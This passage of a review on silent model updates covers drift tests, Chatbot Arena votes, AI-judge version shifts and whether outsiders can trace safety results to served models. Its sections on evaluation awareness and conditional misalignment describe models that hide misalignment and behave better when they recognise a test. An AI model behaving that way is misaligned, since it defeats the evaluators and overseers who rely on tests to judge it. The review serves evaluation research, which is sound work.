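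This is good evidence that the drift was present in Qwen's weights even when its answers looked normal. However, the internal reading also responds to harmless training. Training on correct answers did not make Qwen's behaviour less aligned, but the difference in the power-seeking reading between the original model and this version was about twice the difference between this version and the fully harmful one. Using the reading to detect drift therefore requires a matched harmless version for comparison. It also requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models, whereas anyone who can turn reasoning off can run the behavioural test.

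### Changes to the test protocol

A safety test should be run with reasoning both on and off. One pass through Kaplan's questions, with two answers to each, takes 790 requests, so testing both settings takes 1,580 per version. How the test treats unfinished answers also matters, because discarding them probably hid some drift. Unfinished answers can also show that someone has changed the model, though not whether the change is harmful. The original Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions.

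Some hosted models can't be tested both with and without reasoning. *Risky-Bench* (2026) could compare the two modes in only four of seven models, because one had no reasoning mode and two, including Gemini-3-Flash, couldn't turn reasoning off completely. Testers can instead compare the lowest and highest settings available, though Kaplan's result at 256 tokens suggests that even a "minimal" setting could hide most of a change.

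Questions should also produce baseline scores that can either rise or fall. A second judge, using a seven-point scale, gave 97% of the baseline's answers the top mark. When scores are that high, they can hardly rise, and small differences between versions are hard to detect.

### Small models and deliberate damage

Kaplan tested two open models with 8 to 9 billion weights and damaged them deliberately. It is unknown whether reasoning also hides drift in the much larger commercial models, but similar hiding can occur in them under other conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary conversations and insecure program code. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of standard questions and GPT-4.1 to at most 2.1%. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code,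 which resembled the training data, the rates rose to 25% and 43%. A tester who used only plain questions would have missed nearly all of this misalignment, and an outsider testing a provider's update doesn't know what the new training data looked like.

Outsiders testing a provider's update also lack the controls that make Kaplan's results easy to interpret. They cannot obtain a version of the new model that received the same amount of harmless training, so a drop in refusals after an update might be a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. They also cannot apply known doses to a closed model unless the provider offers fine-tuning. They can calibrate their questions on an open model, but they have to estimate the smallest detectable shift again for each model and setting, because it differed about threefold even between Kaplan's own comparisons.

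The categories are one person's judgement. Somebody else might reasonably count "I'd accept being stopped, but I'd want to explain my concerns first" as aligned. This matters less for measuring change than for giving a model an absolute grade, because the same rule applies to both versions. Misunderstood questions are a bigger problem. Excluding answers that took no position removed 24% to 30% of Llama's paired answers but did not change the main findings. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety questions, that automated judges are unreliable on such answers, and that conclusions can change with the choice of benchmark or judge. Kaplan's second judge, from another model family, agreed with the first on most comparisons, which is some reassurance.

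### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass every repeat of that test and still behave differently with real users. Kaplan's questions are easy to recognise as test questions. Two AI judges rated how likely they were to come from a test, and the average rating was 6 out of 7.

Kaplan found that answers to the most test-like of the 30 self-interest stems drifted no less than answers to the others. In their reasoning, the medical versions mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of questions, about as often as the original Qwen, so the hidden drift doesn't seem to come with more talk of tests.

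Neither check is strong. If nearly all the questions look like tests, comparing the more obvious ones with the slightly less obvious ones can't reveal much. Counting the model's mentions of being tested is impossible with reasoning off, which is where the drift appeared, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain programming notation more often in test-like settings. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests, and it still used the notation 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer doesn't reveal whether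 it recognised the test at the time.

Newer models may more easily recognise the questions in a test that runs for years. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on the scale that Chauvin and colleagues used for change detectors, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These results show what models can do when asked, but not whether they act on this ability unprompted.

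The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects models' safety-related behaviour is mixed. OpenAI states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, describe effects in both directions, since a model might comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

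*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* put the same 444 safety prompts to successive versions of an open model. Mentions of being tested increased by about half on average during the last stage of training. The prompts came from an earlier study of several open models, which found such mentions in about 3% to 6% of answers. In those answers, the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even if mentions doubled from 3% to 6% and the difference were 18 points, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about half a point, which is too small to matter in a test like Kaplan's. Recognising a test without mentioning it might have a larger effect, but nobody can calculate that effect from counts of what models write.

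Training can spoil a long-running test even if the answers never leak. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* found that training on artificial examples resembling a benchmark can inflate its scores as much as training on the test itself. Keeping the exact questions secret therefore isn't enough if the general format is well known. A tester could hold back some stems from the start and introduce them gradually, using the same side-by-side runs that a coding tracker needs when it replaces tasks.

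Tests built from real conversations are harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) removes the old model's last answer from recent ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all traditional evaluations. OpenAI also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that outsiders can use. The resulting estimates of how often bad behaviour would occur in real use were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data.

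Replaying conversations can't replace Kaplan's questions, because few users ask a chatbot whether it would resist being shut down. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A tester could run both and use the replayed conversations to check whether a shift in the model's answers to the test questions also appears in ordinary use. The tester would need to add new conversations from time to time as people's habits change.

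## Chatbot Arena votes and AI judges: when the grader changes

A model's score can fall without any change to the model if the human graders or the AI judge changes.

### Harsher votes on the same models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of fixed models, meaning dated snapshots or models with published weights.

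The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself on other dates, so a changing mix of models on the site could not have produced the trend. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The researchers' preferred explanation is that better models raised people's standards.

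Visitors' choices between the two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that picked a winner) showed no trend. The 95% interval for the change in the stronger model's share extends at most 1.9 points in either direction. That share was less stable in 2023, when it fell by as much as 9 points, but the site had few votes then.

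Tracking only how often visitors rejected both answers would have shown a steady decline in models that were supposed to stay unchanged. Across the whole site, the same measure would have hidden real progress. A typical model from August 2024 has an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

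### Prompts, voters, the website and the servers

Harsher voters are only one possible cause of the monthly rise. The table shows how much of the rise remained when Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked for other causes.

| Possible cause | Check | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | adjusting for language, code, maths and seven kinds of difficulty | 1.63 points |
| Harder prompts | only easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
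| Different voters | the same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | the same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| A changed website | only trends between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Changed serving | only dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Changed serving | only models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |

The evidence about voters is the most convincing. The rise persisted when the researchers compared each voter's earlier and later votes, which suggests that it did not come only from new, more critical visitors. Visitors who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. However, the site identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office.

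The evidence about prompts is weaker, because the public data don't include their text. The closest thing to a fixed set of questions was a group of prompts that many people had sent. The rise in that group was 1.61 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96, so it could be zero. The steady ranking doesn't rule out harder prompts either, since they could make both answers worse without changing which was better.

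The rise also wasn't always gradual. On 7 August 2024, a week before the end of the data, the share of "both are bad" votes jumped by almost 9 points as traffic surged. People's standards are unlikely to change that much in a day. Without that week, the share still rises by 1.56 points a month.

### Eight of forty models

Arena or a provider could still have changed a fixed model's system prompt or maximum answer length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore checked whether answers from the 40 models with enough data had become longer or shorter. They counted a model as stable if its answer length changed by less than 0.5% a month, or by less than 1% a month with no statistically significant trend.

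Only eight models passed. Some of the others failed because their estimates were imprecise, but 24 of the 32 had a statistically significant trend, based on the standard errors in the paper. Claude 3 Opus's answers became 3.2% shorter each month, and Llama 3 70B's became 5.9% longer.

Llama's weights are public and fixed, so its longer answers must have come from different settings or different prompts. The researchers adjusted only for the opposing model, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English, so a trend in answer length does not prove that the way a model was served changed. It does show that something other than the voters was changing. Most of these models kept the same version name and perhaps the same weights, but not everything the voters saw stayed the same.

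The main finding, a rising share of "both are bad" votes, also holds for pairs in which both models' answers stayed about the same length. These pairs received 42,103 votes, about 3% of the total, and their share rose by 1.16 points a month, compared with 1.71 overall. Their share was also lower to begin with, so relative to the average, both rises are about a tenth per month. Stable length doesn't rule out a change in quality, since a model stored at lower precision may write answers that are just as long but slightly worse. Rising standards probably explain much of the trend, but the 1.71 points are not a pure measure of them.

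### Using other pairs as a reference

A tracker can correct for a trend that many models share even if its cause is unknown. For each of 18 models with enough votes, the researchers estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes had changed from month to month on pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results. For instance, if the share on the other pairs had risen by 6 points since January, they would subtract 6 points from the model's share.

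Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise, and the average change was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month, with three models still rising significantly and one falling significantly. Those four would be the ones to investigate.

The correction removes the effect of anything the pairs have in common, including harder prompts or a new site-wide setting. This makes it useful for tracking, but the fact that it works isn't evidence that voters caused the trend. A provider could apply the same method to its own user ratings by still showing some users a frozen older model. It can't tell from complaints alone whether users' expectations have risen or the product has got worse, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed real faults after users complained.

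### Five new versions of an essay judge

AI judges can change abruptly because testers replace them when a new version comes out. Few studies measure the effect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, reports results from one five-week period and no later retest.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models each grade 977 Portuguese practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and in all five the average score differed between versions by more than chance would explain.

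| Older and newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched its AI grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two terms, its pupils' writing would appear to get much worse. Newer judges aren't always stricter, so nobody can guess whether scores should be corrected up or down.

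The usual check on a judge, its correlation with human graders, can't detect this problem, because the correlation stays the same if the judge takes 100 points off every essay. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

The audit compared openly named versions, so it is not evidence of silent updates. Sunkavalli used all of them through Amazon's hosting service, and some of each shift could come from how Amazon served the model. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. But the record of that date is in Sunkavalli's own files, and the public copy went up only after the data were collected. Sunkavalli also reports predictions that failed, which is some reassurance. One was that agreement with human graders would stay the same when the judge's severity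 changed.

### The GPT-4o judge result that vanished

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, by Zewen Liu, attributes a much larger change to a silent update. An effect that averaged 1.176 in eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, even though the judge was the same dated GPT-4o snapshot. The design of the experiment makes the zeros hard to explain by an update.

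An AI agent chooses at random among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step or using analogies. The judge compares each answer with one from a standard method. The method the agent used gets more weight in later choices if its answer wins and less if it loses. The effect is the difference in final weights between two agents trained beforehand on different kinds of task. It is zero only if both agents end up with identical weights.

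Every verdict changes a weight, and the two agents make separate random choices, so they should almost never finish with identical weights, even if the judge has lost all its preferences. Liu's baseline, a judge that answers at random, produced clearly uneven weights. The exact zeros therefore most likely mean that the weights never moved because the software received no usable verdicts.

Other results in the paper also suggest a fault. Liu excluded one GPT-4o result as a "data artifact" because the weights were perfectly even and the accuracy was zero. Failed requests could easily produce both. Zeros were also common with other judges, appearing in 97% of runs when DeepSeek graded its own answers and in 83% with one Qwen model.

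The effect returned on 27 June, when Liu reached the same GPT-4o snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and measured 1.254 over five runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks, unless the two services were using different versions. The paper describes a DMXAPI test as a replication through the official API, but its list of limitations says that nobody attempted one.

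The May and June runs had gone through an intermediary called api2d, which could itself have changed. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, 11 of 24 endpoints at unofficial resellers failed a test of the model's identity. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers and repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model. Seven of the 35 switched between matching the official service and differing from it. Some of those switches may be borderline results. A change at the official provider is a less likely explanation, because the researchers collected new official answers each time.

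All eight June runs used the same intermediary and presumably the same software, so a fault in either could have affected every run. An update by OpenAI is possible, but a fault in the software or the connection explains the zeros better.

Counting the verdicts the software received in June would probably settle the question. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, recommend that testers keep a log of how the software read each verdict and what it did when it couldn't read one.

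### Correcting a score for a new judge

A tester can measure a judge's shift with a frozen reference, in this case a set of stored answers that never change. Suppose the tester replaced the judge between May and June:

| | May, old judge | June, new judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen answers | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Monitored model's current answers | 80 | 74 | −6 |

The frozen answers can't have become worse, so the new judge is 4 points stricter on them. Subtracting those 4 points from the monitored model's fall of 6 leaves about 2 points, which may come from a change in the model or from chance. If both falls have a standard error of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4, so the remaining 2 points are not statistically significant.

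The correction assumes that the new judge is stricter by the same amount on both sets of answers. Suppose instead that it grades weak answers as before but takes 8 points off strong ones. The average score on a frozen set with equal numbers of each would fall by 4 points. If three quarters of the monitored model's answers are strong, the new judge alone would lower its average score by 6 points, which would account for the entire drop.

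Real judges do break this assumption. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models grade the same machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. A correction based on a frozen set of weak proposals would therefore move the scores of strong ones in the wrong direction.

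The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. No correction could repair these scores. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 requests on a frozen set before adopting it. If most scores are the same, the tester should reject the judge. If the order of the answers has changed too much, the tester should regrade everything or keep the old judge. Subtracting a fixed amount is reasonable only if the order has mostly stayed the same.

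The tester doesn't need this assumption if the frozen set is the monitored model's own May answers to the same questions. The new judge then grades both the May and June answers, and the tester can compare the grades question by question. The result still depends on whether the new judge grades well. If the old judge is available, the tester should have it grade the June answers too. If only one judge's grades show a decline, the result depends on which judge's standard is used, and people should read some of the answers.

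### How many frozen answers are enough

Large shifts can be detected with few essays. In Sunkavalli's data, regrading the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Measuring the shift precisely is harder. After calibration on 100 human-graded essays, the false 133-point decline disappeared on average, but a single calibration could still be wrong by about 13 points.

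A tester who doesn't know when a hosted judge might change has to keep checking it. *Who Drifted* describes doing this by mixing answers with fixed human grades into the judge's normal work. With 200 such answers, and one regraded for every five new items, the method detected a switch between two Gemini judges in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers, and one regraded for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 trials on each dataset.

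Testers who regrade too little can also mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. In a simulation where the judge became much harsher, the smaller set showed the change so slowly that the monitor attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 trials on the first dataset. Testers should also correct each criterion separately, because a stricter prompt in *Who Drifted* lowered helpfulness scores but slightly raised verbosity scores.

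The human grades have to be from the same period. The Arena votes suggest that people might grade the same answers more harshly a year later, so adding new human grades to an old frozen set could itself cause drift. A tester who needs more grades can ask the new graders to regrade some of the old answers too.

### Exact matching, pinned judges and regrading

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
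|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | the same answer always gets the same grade | works only for short, definite answers, and formatting can change the score |
| Pinned hosted judge | can grade open-ended answers | the provider can change the serving layer or retire the model |
| Pinned open judge on the tester's own machine | the tester controls the weights and the software | may be a weaker grader than the best hosted models |
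| Regrading stored answers | puts old and new answers on the same standard, even after the old judge is gone | every change of judge means grading the old answers again |

Exact matching is the best choice when the task allows it, provided the tester also keeps the grading program fixed and saves the raw answers. For longer answers, an AI judge pinned to one version is usually consistent enough. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.54% agreement when judges graded the same answers five times at temperature zero. In Kaplan's drift test, the judge also added far less noise than the tested model.

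A judge that grades consistently over a few days may still become unavailable during a test that runs for years. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli between the Portuguese and English parts of the essay study, so it never graded the English essays. A tester who had relied on it and saved only the scores could not have linked them to a new judge's scores. Saving the answers would have let the new judge regrade them all. An open judge run on the tester's own machine stays available as long as the tester keeps the files, and it can also be used to check a stronger hosted judge.

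## Can outsiders tell which version was evaluated?

Saved answers and a fixed grader let a tester compare a model's behavior over time, but they don't show whether the safety results a provider published at release describe the model its customers now use. The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined nine providers and found that outsiders couldn't tell this for any of them.

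### Nine providers and 29 questions

The providers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about each provider. The questions cover version names, change logs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and whether outsiders may run tests. The rater also answered four questions about each of seven hosts that serve models from several developers, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI. More than 270 entries record the evidence, each with a source, an access date and a quoted passage.

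A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers again, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. A zero means only that the rater found no public evidence, and a company may do more in private. Where all nine providers scored zero, the researchers also searched for counterexamples, so those zeros are probably the most reliable.

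The totals range from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37, but they are a poor guide to whether outsiders can trace a safety result to a model. A provider can earn three points for giving long notice before it retires a model, but only one for naming the exact snapshot that was evaluated. Anthropic was the only provider to earn that point, and it came third, behind OpenAI in first place.

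### From a safety report to the served model

Providers usually publish safety results in a system card or model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. A customer who wants to rely on those results months later needs four things:

1. The card names the exact snapshot that the provider tested.
2. Customers can still request that snapshot.
3. The card describes the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.
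4. An outsider can check that the system answering under that name is the one the provider tested, including its system prompt and filters.

Abraham and Bucknall call this a chain of custody, the legal term for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. The table lists their main counts.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
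| Publishes safety figures | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a model name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
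| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Outsiders usually can't trace an evaluation to a specific version, because the system card gives only the name of a model family. Anthropic is the partial exception. It states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released snapshot, and the model's ID is fixed. But some of the card's dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but customers can't reproduce those figures on the released model.

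Testers can no longer query a model on a host that has retired it, but another host may still offer it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. A tester could have continued testing it through Amazon for those 143 days, but with a different serving layer.

Outsiders cannot confirm which version of a model was evaluated. An API response includes a model name, but the provider fills in that field, and no provider gives outsiders a way to check it against the weights, system prompt and filters that produced the answer.

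Outsiders may also need to know which content policy applied to a model version, because the policy can be part of the grading. OpenAI's main safety measure for GPT-5 is the share of answers that an AI grader rates as acceptable under the relevant OpenAI policy. If OpenAI revised the policy, the same answers could get a different score, and a reader who didn't know which revision the grader had used might mistake this for a change in the model.

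### Where the paper's text and scores disagree

The paper has several inconsistencies. According to the text, four providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the item code gives three. The paper describes Anthropic as "partially" naming its evaluated snapshot but gives it a full point, because the question allows only 0 or 1. It calls Cohere the highest-scoring provider, which is true only as a percentage (22 of 35 points, against OpenAI's 23 of 37), because the two chatbot questions did not apply to Cohere. It also gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, although Anthropic documents that name as a fixed snapshot.

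A more important discrepancy affects the main finding. In the appendix, a model passes if outsiders can use public information to match the model in the API to a published safety evaluation. The main text uses a much stricter test, under which outsiders must be able to verify that the served weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the provider evaluated. Claude Opus 4.7 arguably passes the appendix's test, because a customer who trusts Anthropic can match the fixed ID to the system card. The count of zero therefore holds under the main text's test, but it could be one under the appendix's.

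### GPT-5's labels

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, and gpt-5-main, a faster model that answers most questions in ChatGPT. API customers could request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to show which dated snapshot produced the results.

A reader can make a good guess. The snapshot is probably some form of gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI states in the card that the API gives direct access to the thinking model, and the snapshot and the card are both dated 7 August 2025. But OpenAI could have run the tests on a slightly earlier candidate, and it could have removed the doubt by naming the tested version in the card.

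The problem is worse for people who use ChatGPT. There, a router chooses between the two models, and OpenAI keeps training it on signals such as when users switch models. The choice affects safety. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. Suppose the router sent 20% of such prompts to gpt-5-thinking. The overall rate would be

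0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 6.6% = 5.4%

If an update to the router raised that share to 50%, the rate would fall to about 3.6%, even though neither model had changed. Nobody can calculate ChatGPT's rate from the separate results without knowing what share the router sends to each model.

OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses extra computation in parallel, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good enough proxy. The card's figures for older models such as o3 come from the latest versions of those models, and OpenAI warns that the figures may differ slightly from those it published at launch. A reader who compared o3's scores in two cards could therefore be comparing two versions of o3.

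OpenAI kept this style of naming the next year. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the label is gpt-5.4-thinking, again without a date.

### Eleven versions of deepseek-chat

With DeepSeek, outsiders have the opposite problem. The company records which version it served on each date, but it scored zero on all seven questions about safety evaluations, so there is no published result to connect to any of them. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives this history for the name deepseek-chat:

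| From | Version served |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

The first ten are the releases Abraham and Bucknall counted over nineteen months. These were not silent updates by their definition, because DeepSeek named and dated each one. But a company that built a product on deepseek-chat in May 2024 and never read the log would still have had its model replaced ten times.

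Some of the changes were large. In March 2025 the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.6 to 59.4. Every before-and-after score that DeepSeek lists for deepseek-chat went up. This may partly reflect which scores the company chose to publish. Customers would have had to run their own tests to find out what got worse.

Outside researchers who test deepseek-chat need to record the day of each test, because the month doesn't always identify the version. DeepSeek served three versions under that name in December 2024 and three more in September 2025.

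DeepSeek scheduled the name to end on 24 July 2026, but it has continued to change which models its newer names point to. It put an updated model behind deepseek-v4-flash on 31 July. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash. It also introduced the name deepseek-flash for V4.1 Flash, then switched that name to a later version on 17 October.

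### What a hash can verify

A hash function converts a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different string, so two files with the same string are almost certainly identical. The hosting company Replicate labels each version of a model with a 64-character string. Abraham and Bucknall describe this string as a content hash and consider it the strongest form of version naming in their sample.

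A version string on Replicate identifies a model's code and software dependencies as well as its weights. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, a model's maintainer publishes a new version after retraining it, fixing its code or updating its dependencies. A tester can save the string and request the same version a year later, unless someone has deleted it.

A Replicate customer cannot verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the evaluated one, although Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator could. Replicate returns the version string with each answer, but this is the company's own statement of what it ran. A customer with a copy of the files could calculate the hash of that copy, but not of whatever was running on Replicate's machines.

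Replicate also makes an exception for its more than 100 "official" models, which include Llama 3 70B. Customers request these by name alone, and Replicate promises in *Official models* to keep them up to date with the latest version. These updates are convenient for most customers but unhelpful for repeated testing.

OpenAI or Anthropic could print a hash of the model's weights in each system card and return the same hash with every answer. Outsiders couldn't recalculate the hash, because the weights are secret, but it would still improve on a vague label by making a specific claim that an auditor with access to the weights could check.

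A hash of the weights would not verify the serving layer. It would have stayed correct throughout the 2025 faults that corrupted Claude's output and disrupted its sampling. A provider could also hash the system prompt, filters and settings, which would show that something had changed without revealing the contents. Outsiders can test the whole system for changes with a statistical detector, but they have no baseline answers from the system the provider evaluated.

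### Terms of service and benchmarking

Outsiders who can't verify a published result may not be allowed to repeat the test. Abraham and Bucknall report that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. The six differ greatly in practice.

Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022) explicitly forbids access for "monitoring availability, performance or functionality, or for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", which describes repeated testing almost exactly. Cohere (2025) repeated this ban in its API agreement, and Cohere (2026) still prohibits benchmarking in terms dated 22 July. Read literally, a ban on benchmarking would cover GardenBench's daily tests of Cohere's Command R+ in August 2026, unless the team had permission or used another host.

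The other five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, whose terms restrict competing products. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A researcher who measures and publishes a pass rate isn't developing a competing model, so this clause seems a weak basis for stopping such work. The agreement also bans reverse engineering, which could matter more to someone studying how the service routes requests. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contains no clause on benchmarking.

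Abraham and Bucknall suggest that providers might enforce such clauses, pointing out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, reportedly in part over benchmarking. OpenAI is a direct competitor, however, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. The uncertainty could still deter a small team that can't afford a lawyer or can't risk losing its account. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for testers acting in good faith and rules on which changes providers must disclose.

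### Reasons for disclosing less

Providers have some good reasons to keep details private. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI leaves out some of its defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Publishing full details of these defences, or the exact rules of a safety filter, would help attackers get around them. Routing and numerical precision affect how cheaply a company can serve a model, so competitors would like to know about them. Providers also adjust their software so often that a notice for every change would make it hard for customers to find the few that matter to them.

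Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Together AI discloses numerical precision, which shows that a company can do so and stay in business, although a host of public weights has less to hide than OpenAI does. None of the reasons applies to naming the snapshot behind a safety result. An attacker would gain nothing from learning that a score came from gpt-5-2025-08-07. The case for publishing a dated notice that a filter has changed is less clear, because attackers might use it to decide when to try again.

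### Changes since the survey

The scorecard cites documents that the researchers read in May 2026. Since then, some changes by providers have made versions easier to identify, and others have made it harder. OpenAI has tied the alias chat-latest to its paid ChatGPT plans since August, which gives outsiders a partial link between the chatbot and the API. But GPT-6 Astra's alias and its only snapshot share a name, so even a system card that used the exact API name would not distinguish between them. Anthropic has extended its promise of fixed weights to Claude Fable 5.2, but customers still cannot verify it.

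## How deployers, developers and regulators could use the record

A deployer, meaning a company that builds a hosted model into its own product, has to decide whether to adopt a new version and what to do if the current one changes. The developer has to decide whether to release or withdraw an update. A regulator has to decide whether a change calls for an explanation, a new safety assessment or an order to fix something. Each needs different evidence, and the law requires only some of that evidence.

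| Who | Decision | Evidence needed | Does an AI law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | adopt, delay or replace a version | results for both versions on the deployer's own tasks | not yet; EU duties for some high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| Developer | release, hold or roll back an update | tests of the changed version, then monitoring | partly, for the most capable models in the EU and California |
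| Regulator | question the provider, demand an assessment or order a fix | results tied to a version, and access to the model | the EU has been able to demand both since August 2026 |

### Contracts, tests and gates for deployers

A provider's release notes can't tell an online shop whether a new version still follows the shop's refund rules. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, therefore propose that deployers check this themselves, in three parts:

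- A production contract lists what the model must do, in measurable terms.
- A regression suite sorts the tests into risk categories and scores each one separately, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.
- A compatibility gate compares each score with the contract and blocks the update if any category falls short, until someone has reviewed it.

One example is a release gate for an assistant that writes code for company systems. Database code has to pass more than 95% of its tests, including some mandatory ones. Output in JSON, a structured format that other programs read, has to be valid every time, and a security audit has to find no violations. If the gate blocks an update, the company can change its prompts, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

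The researchers tried the tests by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, through the web interface. They ran 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, three to five times each. The authentication and database functions stayed stable, but the structured output varied a good deal. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Either would break a program that expected the old format.

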